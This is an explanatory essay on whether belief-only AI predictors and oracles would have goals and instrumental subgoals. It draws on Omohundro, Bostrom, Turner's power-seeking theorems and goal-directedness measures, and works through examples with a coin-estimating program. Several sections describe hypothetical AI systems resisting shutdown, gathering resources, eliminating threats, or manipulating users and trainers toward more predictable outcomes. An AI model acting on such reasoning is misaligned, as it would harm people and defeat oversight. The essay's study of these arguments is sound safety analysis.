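# Do AI systems that only form beliefs have goals and instrumental subgoals?

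## Belief-only AI systems and the argument that they would still want things

A belief-only AI system only estimates how probable claims about the world are and reports the results. Researchers call such systems "purely epistemic" (concerned only with knowledge) or "non-agentic", in contrast to AI agents, which take actions such as driving a car or sending an email in pursuit of a goal. Much of the interest in belief-only systems comes from people who worry about agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that an honest predictor without goals of its own would be very useful for forecasting and scientific work, and could vet AI agents' actions before they take them.

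The main doubt about this idea comes from a 2008 argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. If accuracy counts as a goal, a belief-only system would seem to have those reasons too. More computing power would sharpen its estimates, and a world with fewer surprises would be easier to predict, so the system could have reason to seek both even though nobody programmed it to. Whether the argument applies to such a system depends on how the system works, much of which the word "belief" doesn't specify.

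### Beliefs, predictors, oracles and boxes

A belief distribution is a list of the ways the world might be, with a probability attached to each, so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, a system with such a distribution might give a 2% probability to a certain volcano erupting this year and 98% to it not erupting. A system with a broader scope spreads its probabilities over an enormous number of detailed hypotheses, and anyone can read off an answer to any question that those hypotheses cover.

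Bayes' rule specifies how probabilities should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H) is the prior probability and P(H | E) is the posterior. Suppose strong tremors occur in 60% of the years in which the volcano erupts and in 3% of the years in which it does not. With a prior of 2%, the probability of an eruption after strong tremors is 0.6 × 0.02 divided by (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98), or about 29%. Given the prior and the evidence, exactly one posterior is correct. The formula has no term for whether an eruption would be good or who will read the result.

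*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run exactly. One part of AIXI forms beliefs. It assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, starting with higher probabilities for simpler ones, and updates these by Bayes' rule. Another part plans, using those beliefs to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Removing the planning part would leave a belief-only system. Some recent results cited in the paper suggest that this system could still be powerful, since the belief-forming part could in principle do most of what AIXI does.

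A predictor is a system that takes an input, such as a question, and returns a probability. Bengio and colleagues write its output as Q(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x, and want it to approximate the exact posterior. The output can be wrong because the approximation is poor, or because the posterior itself is based on too little data or a bad prior. A predictor can also provide a lot of information about agents. If asked whether a swindler will lie to his next victim, it should give a high probability, and doing so is not lying.

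An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Genewein and colleagues apply the word to systems that might answer at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of their own, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe the older research on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. It is safer to define an oracle by this limit on its output, which leaves open whether it has goals.

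A boxed AI runs in a restricted environment with few channels to the outside, such as a computer in a locked room with no network connection and one screen for its replies. Any kind of AI can be boxed, including a reward-seeking agent, and a predictor is not boxed if it runs on the open internet.

### Why almost any goal would lead to the same subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, and summarised it at a conference in Memphis that March. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so given its goal, it should resist. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to roughly this point. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the example to resources, since the robot needs computing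 power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors. It also has reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. Omohundro thought operating-system barriers around its code would not be enough to prevent this, because the robot would treat them as another problem to solve.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with something else, and Bostrom identified five kinds that agents with very different final goals would share: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, which seems harmless and purely intellectual. Bostrom argued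 that in many situations this agent would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats, possibly including humans.

One of his footnotes comes even closer to the belief-only case. An agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep testing whether it had really made 32, gathering resources for further tests, as long as it expected no alternative to be better. The paperclips already exist by then, so all the later effort goes into making the agent more confident that they do.

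Stripped of the examples, the argument goes like this:

1. The system has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and later events affect how far it succeeds.
2. It can act in more than one way, and it picks the action that it expects to serve the goal best.
3. For almost any final goal, a system has better chances if it goes on running, keeps that goal, thinks better and commands more resources.
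4. A sufficiently intelligent system recognises this.
5. It therefore pursues survival, self-improvement and the rest as subgoals, unless they cost more than they bring.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. "Goal Realization" (step 3) is the claim that certain things would help with many goals. "Goal Pursuit" (step 5) is the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue those things. Thorstad's objection is that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He also notes in passing that arguments from the first claim to the second often assume that AI systems have goals and optimise them. That assumption is in dispute for belief-only systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power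 by default?* (2025) likewise limits the prediction to agents with at least minimal instrumental rationality, and treats it as debatable whether every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent in that sense.

Omohundro partly settled the point by defining an intelligent system, in his talk, as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world, which excludes belief-only systems. But he also gave a reason to expect AI systems to become goal-directed. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit it. Agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) avoid this problem, so an AI that examines itself has an incentive to become one.

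But this pressure works through losses, and a system that owns nothing and makes no trades has nothing to lose. Bostrom similarly observed that an agent whose probabilities don't add up can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never bets, it may lose little by leaving them uncorrected. He also pointed out that in the standard models, information that will never affect any decision has zero value, so a system that only updates and reports lacks the usual reason to seek knowledge. The chess robot seeks knowledge to make better moves, but this system has no later moves to improve, so if it pursues accuracy at all, it must do so as a final goal.

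### Four conditions

The steps presuppose four things about a system:

1. It has options: more than one output or action is open to it.
2. It ranks those options by their consequences.
3. It models how its own choice affects those consequences.
4. What it ranks by extends past the present step.

An ordinary chess program shows why the third condition matters. It can choose among the legal moves, and it ranks them by the positions they lead to many moves ahead. But it models only the board and the pieces, not its power switch, so none of the lines of play it can examine involves protecting the switch. Omohundro's robot has a wider model, and when he explained why a system would clarify and guard its goals, he stated explicitly that it needs at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

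Bostrom himself stated the fourth condition in his case for self-preservation, which begins with a final goal that "extends some way into the future". A system that ranks its outputs only by the quality of its present answer gains nothing, by that measure, from existing tomorrow. Researchers call such systems myopic, and Genewein and colleagues allow that myopia could in principle prevent the subgoals, at least to some degree.

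The first two conditions are easier to misjudge. An exact Bayesian updater fails the first because its prior and evidence leave only one correct posterior. A system that compares several candidate answers and returns the one that best fits its evidence does have options, and it chooses among them. But it fails the second condition because it ranks the answers by how well they fit the evidence, not by what would happen once somebody read them.

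The ranking can also happen outside the system. Developers who train a model by rewarding answers that human evaluators like are ranking answers by their effect on people, even if the finished model contains nothing that plans. Bengio and colleagues see this as a selection pressure towards outputs that steer the world instead of describing it. The second condition therefore has to be applied to both the system and the process that produced it.

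These tests are informal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes clear that we still lack precise definitions for measuring an AI system's goals and beliefs. Failing a test removes one argument for expecting a system to seek power, but the system can still do harm if it is badly wrong or if someone with bad intentions uses it.

### What "purely epistemic" might mean

Two AI safety researchers, Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes, tried in an online exchange to define a "purely epistemic" system, but did not agree. An agreed definition might have settled the matter by ruling out goals.

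Their example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has proved yet. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet well gain wealth and more influence over later prices. Byrnes proposed that a system is purely epistemic if its updates come from things being true or false, rather than good or bad. Logical induction meets this criterion because a trader's wealth depends on which statements turn out to be true, but a system that learns from rewards does not meet it.

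Demski accepted that one can define the phrase this way but thought the definition beside the point. Updating on truth favours hypotheses that predict well, and in a rich enough space of hypotheses, some of those will also behave like agents. In his market example, a trader who is influential from the start buys a pattern of statements, and the resulting price changes lead the human trainer to act in ways that reinforce that pattern. The trader profits, so the market has rewarded manipulation even though every update came from truth and falsehood, as Byrnes required. Researchers call a part like this an inner optimiser because it searches for ways to reach its own objective inside a larger system.

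So Demski offered a stricter definition, on which a purely epistemic system contains no optimisation, inner or outer, except optimisation for accuracy. This rules out the scheming trader, but it is far harder to check than Byrnes's definition, which can be applied by reading the update rule. Demski's requires knowing what has developed inside the system, which is a research problem for a large trained network. Byrnes doubted that a capable system needs such a rich space of hypotheses. He argued that the part that holds the beliefs could come from a limited class of models, with any agency arising from the whole system around it.

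Even the stricter definition needs a further clause, because "accuracy" doesn't specify whether beliefs should change to match the world or the world should change to match beliefs. Philosophers call this distinction direction of fit and usually trace it to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both papers say butter but the basket holds margarine, the man has put the wrong thing in his basket and the detective has made an error in his record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they ought to change to match the world. Desires are like the shopping list because someone who has one tries to change the world to match it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a system with only beliefs would do nothing, although Bostrom, who reports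 the view, does not rest his own theses on it.

A measure of accuracy records only how far a system's beliefs differ from the world. Changing either the beliefs or the world can reduce that difference, and the measure does not distinguish between the two. Demski therefore added that the optimisation must only change the beliefs to fit the world, which means that it has to ignore the effects of the system's own predictions.

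Demski did not recommend building such a system. It would be relatively safe from hidden goals, but if people came to trust it widely, it could unintentionally make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He counts beliefs as a type of decision because they have effects once people see them. Users can also turn predictions into plans. For example, someone might ask a powerful predictor what he will do next, assuming he will soon own a death ray, and an accurate answer would amount to instructions. Demski concluded that even "purely epistemic" systems make some important decisions and should take some responsibility for making them well.

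Byrnes kept beliefs and preferences separate. Sometimes more than one prediction would come true if the system made it. For example, a system might stand up because it expected to, and otherwise have stayed seated. Accuracy then gives no reason to choose one prediction over another, and Byrnes held that whatever breaks the tie is a preference, not a belief. The two men agreed that something should break such ties deliberately. They disagreed mainly about whether to place it inside the epistemic system or next to it, and that choice of label does not change what the system will do.

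### Accuracy as a goal and accuracy as a standard

One view is that accuracy is a goal like any other. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For an event whose true probability is p, the best possible forecast is p, which gives an average penalty of p × (1 − p). For a fair coin that is 0.25, which the forecaster can't lower by thinking harder but could lower by loading the coin. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best average penalty falls to 0.09, and if it always lands heads, to zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude more generally that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error would have an implicit incentive to exert control over the world, and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

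The other answer is that a system can meet a standard of accuracy without pursuing accuracy. A pocket calculator gets its sums right, and people judge it by whether it does, but it takes no steps to keep getting them right. Bengio and colleagues defend a far more ambitious version of this idea in their design for a "Scientist AI". They distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes, and they call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Such a predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but it does not choose the answers for those effects.

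The two groups assume different systems. Genewein and colleagues suppose a system that already aims for low future error in a lasting world that its answers help shape, which comes close to granting all four conditions. Bengio and colleagues suppose a predictor fitted to a fixed body of data, whose answers in use never feed back into its training, so it would gain nothing from a more predictable world. Each group can be right about the system it assumes. It is harder to tell which of the two engineers have built when they train a large network to minimize its errors.

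## A Bayesian updater that nobody reads

Suppose a program estimates how often a particular coin lands heads. It receives the result of each toss, updates a probability distribution over the coin's bias, and stores that distribution in memory. It has no screen, network connection or users, so the estimate never leaves the machine. This is about as close as a working program can get to only having beliefs, so it is a good case for examining whether updating on evidence already involves a goal.

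The program estimates θ, the coin's chance of landing heads. Before the first toss, it treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose that ten tosses then give seven heads and three tails. Any particular sequence with those totals has probability θ^7 × (1 − θ)^3, so by Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to that expression. This is the Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one. Its mean is 8 / (8 + 4), or 2/3, which is slightly below the 70% of heads in the data because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half. The posterior probability that the coin favours heads is about 89%.

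Because two numbers specify a Beta distribution, the program needs only two counters, both starting at 1. Each head adds one to the first counter and each tail adds one to the second. If the next toss is a head, the counters hold 9 and 4, and the mean rises to 9/13.

### What the program minimises

These two counters solve an optimisation problem, though nobody would guess it from the code. Let q be any distribution over θ that the program might hold after the tosses, and give it this score, where lower is better:

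score(q) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log P(tosses | θ)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The first term therefore penalises q for moving away from the prior. The second penalises it for favouring biases that make the actual tosses improbable, with E_q denoting an average over q. Three candidates show how the terms trade off after seven heads and three tails:

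| Distribution held after the tosses | Distance from prior | Misfit with tosses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as before the tosses | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Spread evenly between 0.69 and 0.71 | 3.91 | 6.11 | 10.02 |
| Beta(8, 4) | 0.64 | 6.55 | 7.19 |

Learning nothing and jumping to a confident conclusion score almost equally badly. Beta(8, 4) does better than either, and in fact better than every other distribution. To see why, substitute Bayes' rule into the score and rearrange:

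score(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log P(tosses)

The last term doesn't contain q, so the only way to lower the score is to bring q closer to the posterior, and the score is lowest when the two are equal. *Math for AI safety* gives the general form of this result, in which the score is called variational free energy. Minimising free energy reproduces Bayes' rule exactly if the system can hold any distribution. If it can hold only simple distributions, it ends up with the one nearest to the posterior.

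So the program does have an implicit target, but the minimisation varies only q. The tosses are fixed data, so their probability is fixed too, and that probability sets the lowest possible score. Ten heads in a row, which a trick coin could produce, would have allowed a score of 2.40 instead of 7.19. A system that chose its actions to lower the same kind of score might look for a trick coin, as theories of "active inference" allow. This program can't do that, because its calculation doesn't compare coins, real or imagined.

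If the program found the posterior by trial and error, it would have options, but it would still rank them by how well they fit the prior and the recorded tosses, not by their consequences.

### Testing the counters for a goal

Whether minimising this score amounts to having a goal depends on what a goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, which he called taking the intentional stance. *Math for AI safety* describes the stance as increasingly useful for AI agents, since even the operator of an agent that books the wrong flight will ask what it was trying to do. For calculators and compilers, the paper accepts the view that the goal belongs only to the human user.

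The coin program belongs in the same category as the calculators. We could predict that it will hold Beta(8, 4) by assuming that it wants an accurate estimate, but counting the tosses gives the same answer with less effort. The assumption would also lead us to expect the program to get another thousand tosses if that were easy, when in fact it just waits for whatever tosses arrive.

Economists define an agent's goals more formally as its utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The first is that the agent can compare any two gambles. The second is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The third is that small enough changes in the probabilities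 don't reverse its preferences. The fourth is that if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change that preference.

The resulting definition fits almost anything. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the system does what it actually does and 0 to every other history. This makes both the coin program and a brick utility maximisers. A function that gives all outcomes the same value fits the program's behaviour equally well, since everything is optimal under it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney takes a system with such a uniform function to have in effect no final goals, and doubts that it is a genuine agent.

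In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between such descriptions into a calculation. They described a device by its outputs for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They illustrated the method with an object moving around a small grid. If an object took the shortest route to the same square from every starting point, naming that square would describe its behaviour much more briefly than listing all its moves.

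The coin program outputs nothing, and both kinds of description can predict that perfectly, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. Anyone who starts out favouring simple descriptions will conclude that the program is a device, because "outputs nothing" is simpler than any goal combined with a reason for never acting on it.

### What would change if the wiring changed

A test that looks only at a system's actual behaviour may classify it as an agent when it isn't one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently.

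Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for heading left. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse starts heading left after learning about the change over many trials, then the cheese was a reason for its earlier choice. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite to where it heads should also change its behaviour.

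The same experiment works on the coin program. Suppose an engineer connects the first counter to the building's power supply so that the program gets ten times as much computing power whenever that counter exceeds 50. An agent that wanted computing power and knew about the connection would start counting tails as heads. The program's rule doesn't depend on what the counters are connected to, so it keeps adding one for each head and isn't an agent under this definition.

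The answer changes if the test also covers the programmer. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, the same way. A finished policy that no longer learns usually fails the test, but the training process that produced it passes. Likewise, a programmer who knew about the power supply might have written a different coin program. The goal in that case is the programmer's, and we can't use it to predict what the counters will do tonight.

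Passing the wiring test requires knowledge of how the world works. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that keep choosing well as the causes around them change. Under certain assumptions, anyone who knew what such a system was trying to achieve could use its choices to recover an approximate causal model of the relevant parts of its environment. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a system with a causal model will act competently. A much larger version of the coin program could have an excellent causal model of the whole building and still ignore the wire.

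### A measure of goal-directedness

Definitions that only sort systems into agents and non-agents don't measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

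To allow for imperfect systems, they consider every level of success at the goal that is possible in the situation. For each level, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. They then pick the level whose predictions fit the system best. For a single choice among n options, the result is

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the system's choices under the best such prediction − log(1/n)

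In the paper's version of the mouse example, the mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess between the two directions has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, not whether it succeeds.

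MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for any goal whose achievement it can't affect. This covers nearly every goal we might attribute to a coin program. Its counters don't affect the building's computing power, the next toss or anyone's opinion of the coin, so its goal-directedness towards each of these is zero.

The result is different when the goal is accuracy, because the program does affect how accurate its estimate is. Suppose it stores its estimate to the nearest hundredth, which leaves 101 possible values. Let the goal be a small squared error between that estimate and the coin's true bias, which was drawn at random with all values equally likely. After any sequence of ten tosses, the best choice is the value nearest to the posterior mean, and the program always stores that value. Its goal-directedness is therefore the maximum for 101 options, which is log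 101, or about 4.6. That is far above the mouse's score, partly because the maximum rises with the number of options.

So the counters do have a goal under one serious definition. But the program only chooses what number to store, and that choice affects only the gap between the number and a bias that is already fixed. Storing a number can't bring about more computing power or a longer life, so neither can be an intermediate step towards accuracy. A system can therefore be maximally goal-directed towards accuracy in this sense and have no instrumental subgoals.

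### Looking inside

Another approach is to define goals by what goes on inside a system. The AI researcher Richard Ngo listed six traits that together make a system goal-directed, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges those plans by their outcomes.
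- Scale: it takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it revises the plan when circumstances change.

The coin program has none of these traits to any interesting degree. Its distribution covers only the coin's bias, so it can't represent itself, and it has no plans that could be long, coherent or flexible. A new toss changes its estimate but not how it works. Kenton and colleagues consider Ngo's notion much more demanding than their own and find that each trait is open to interpretation. There is little to interpret in the counters, but for a large neural network it could matter a great deal whether some internal process counts as planning.

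The 2026 paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes to settle by experiment whether a system has goals. It looks for mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep that information stable, and uses interventions to distinguish them from systems that only appear to have goals. A similar test on the coin program would change the first counter from 8 to 3. The program would carry on from 3, so nothing in it protects the estimate. But a version that kept a list of all the tosses and recounted them every hour would restore the 8. That looks more like defending a goal, even though both versions compute the same posterior and the second would do nothing to stop someone from tampering with its list. An experimenter would have to find out what a system keeps stable, and how, before inferring a goal from a value's return to what it was.

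### Where the definitions disagree

Most of the definitions agree that the coin program has no goals. The exceptions are utility representation, which counts everything as having goals, and the measure by MacDermott and colleagues when the goal is accuracy itself. The definitions disagree far more about systems that act. For instance, a chess-playing network that no longer learns would usually count as goal-directed under the intentional stance, because assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves well. It would also score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. But under the causal definition only the training process would be an agent, because the network would keep giving checkmate even if someone changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game.

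Kenton and colleagues object that *Agents and Devices* works badly for very simple choices, because the description of a system that only chooses between left and right is already too short for a goal to shorten it. MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal method gives only a yes or no answer, and that someone must first label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them.

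Every test based on behaviour alone is also limited because, according to *Math for AI safety*, the same behaviour is always compatible with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. The coin program's silence would fit a system that wants nothing, but it would equally fit one that wants to take over the building and believes it has no way to act, or one that is waiting for a better moment. This isn't a concern with two counters, because anyone can read the code and see that it contains no such goal. Reading the code reveals much less about the goals of a network with billions of learned parameters.

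The causal definition is the most useful of these for the question of subgoals, because it directly tests whether a system ranks its options by their consequences. The coin program fails that test. A high accuracy score doesn't change that, because a system can get one without influencing anything except its own estimate.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the argument that most goals lead to the same subgoals. Their proof applies to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a system moves between states. The action it takes at each step determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

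Suppose a robot has two buttons. "Off" switches it off forever. "On" leads to a corridor with two rooms, A and B, and the robot can pick either room and stay there forever. The robot maximises its average reward over the long run, so the moment in the corridor doesn't count. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state has which reward. Of the six ways to assign them, two give the highest reward to being off and four give it to one of the rooms. "On" is therefore the right button in two thirds of cases, although nothing in the set-up makes rooms better than being off. With nine rooms instead of two, it would be right in nine tenths of cases.

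The paper defines power as, roughly, the future reward that an optimal policy could collect from a state, averaged over the possible reward functions. In the example, being off is worth 2 on average. The corridor is worth as much as the better of its two rooms, which is 2 in a third of cases and 3 in the rest, or about 2.67 on average. So the button that gives the robot more options also gives it more power.

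The general theorem compares the futures that two actions make available. For every policy, we can record how often the system will visit each state, giving later visits less weight. Suppose the records available after the first action include a copy of all those available after the second, with some state names swapped. In the example, renaming "off" as "room A" produces such a copy. If no alternative action leads to the same states, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across the possible reassignments of rewards. "Tend to" in the paper's title means only this. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), stresses that the tendency comes from symmetries in the network of states, not from treating machines as human.

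If both of the robot's buttons connect to the corridor, they are equally good whatever the rewards are, since each gives access to the same rooms. Each button's futures include a copy of the other's, so the theorem yields only a tie. The same is true of the coin program's effects on the outside world. Even if we treat each of the 101 numbers it might store as a separate action, the same events follow in the building whichever number it stores. Every action is optimal for every reward function, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one action over another.

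If we count the number in memory as part of the world, each of the 101 actions leads to its own slightly different state, but none leaves the program with more options than any other. If we assign rewards to these states at random, each number is best about one time in 101. This produces a random preference for some number, with no preference for survival or resources.

Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. If the acts have exactly the same expected consequences, their expected utilities are equal under every desire. Gallow thinks the consequences of a real decision should usually include the choice itself, so a system could simply prefer storing 0.67 to storing 0.66. But that would be a preference for the act itself, and would not make the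 act a means to something else.

### How far the theorems go for systems that do act

Even for systems with real choices, critics doubt that these theorems show as much as people think. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the inference to AI taking power from humanity. That worry requires agents to seek power to a catastrophic degree, whereas the theorem concerns options and, through them, shutdown. Thorstad finds no detailed argument for the paper's further conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Power in the paper's sense is also just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

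He also invented a case to show how much the theorem's result depends on counting states. He replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either that is true, and engineers have an easy way to divert dangerous agents into harmless activity, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In the second case, the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. The same doubt applies to counting the coin program's 101 memory states as 101 different outcomes.

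Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Most rearrangements of his own values would lead him to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but that doesn't make him likely to rob her. What matters is how an agent came to have its values, and the theorem doesn't model training. This seems right, but it only removes a reason to expect power-seeking. We still have to find out what training produces.

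A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares bears more directly on accuracy. They modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that can move resources between them. If the agent has no preferences about a region, it will strip that region whenever the resources help it elsewhere. Even an agent that cares somewhat about the region will do so if the gain is large enough. Suppose an agent cares only about the accuracy of one number in its memory, can act anywhere, and can use more resources to improve that number. It would be indifferent to every other region, including the ones with people in them. The result gives a formal counterpart to Bostrom's agent that only wants the decimals of pi, but it doesn't apply to the coin program, which has no actions in any region.

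Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks this result is true but unsurprising, and compares it with his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He replies that the model takes as given how much the agent cares about each region, and that the agent's designers could make sure it cares about the one where humans live. He also raises what he calls the wise fool problem: the agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet their minds are simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. Both replies concern what agents will value, so they don't apply to an agent that does value only its own accuracy.

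Gallow tested the convergence thesis by supposing that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He found that such an agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires in many decisions, and towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, the agent might have to either take one prize today and end the game, or wait and choose from four others tomorrow. Today's prize is its favourite in only one case out of five, so it will usually wait.

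But he found no general bias towards survival or resources, and in his clearest example, keeping options open conflicts with survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Since playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires will usually play, all else being equal. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute Gallow's support for desire preservation, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

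All of this concerns agents that already have desires. Gallow asks at the start why an intelligent system couldn't play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything, calls the concern fair, and sets it aside for the sake of argument.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random final goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the first.

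But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proved that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what such agents will tend to prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one would prefer the first situation, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that is happy with only one outcome would prefer the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So we can't say which situation an agent would choose without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such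 power would help with almost any goal.

His definition also explains why survival and knowledge usually count as power. A dead agent can bring about only one distribution of outcomes, the one that follows from doing nothing. A living agent can normally bring about that one and others too. Free information can widen the range because an agent can act differently depending on what it learns. Neither survival nor knowledge gives the coin program power, because the outside world faces the same distribution of outcomes whether or not the program is running, and however many tosses it has seen.

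## An oracle that must decide how to think

The coin program never has to choose what to compute, because adding one to a counter already gives the exact posterior. A forecaster with a wider scope has to approximate. Three hundred yes-or-no facts, for example, can combine in 2^300 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could store a probability for each combination. The forecaster therefore has to decide which hypotheses to examine, which data to look at and when to stop.

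*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) responds to people who propose a superintelligence that only answers questions and assume it would need no goals. Yudkowsky argues that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data and pick an answer. To become so intelligent, it probably also has to improve its own code. Very few arrangements of a computer's memory would do any of this, so the system has to reach one of those few. In his view, the goal of answering questions therefore leads to subgoals such as better problem-solving strategies, better code and more information.

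He thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But you had to look at a watch, which you had bought, and you learned to turn your head because you were a curious infant.

The point about small targets proves less than it seems to, because a program can reach a small target without choosing anything. If each of the coin program's two counters has eight bits, together they can hold 65,536 different settings, and the program always reaches the one correct setting by following a rule the programmer chose. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a system whose programmers have not fixed the steps in advance, because that system must itself compare different ways of thinking.

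### What an hour of computing is worth

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program could make that comparison. They treated each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. For a chess program, analysing a position further is worthwhile only if it might change the move. The value of the analysis is the expected improvement in the move, minus the harm done by using up time.

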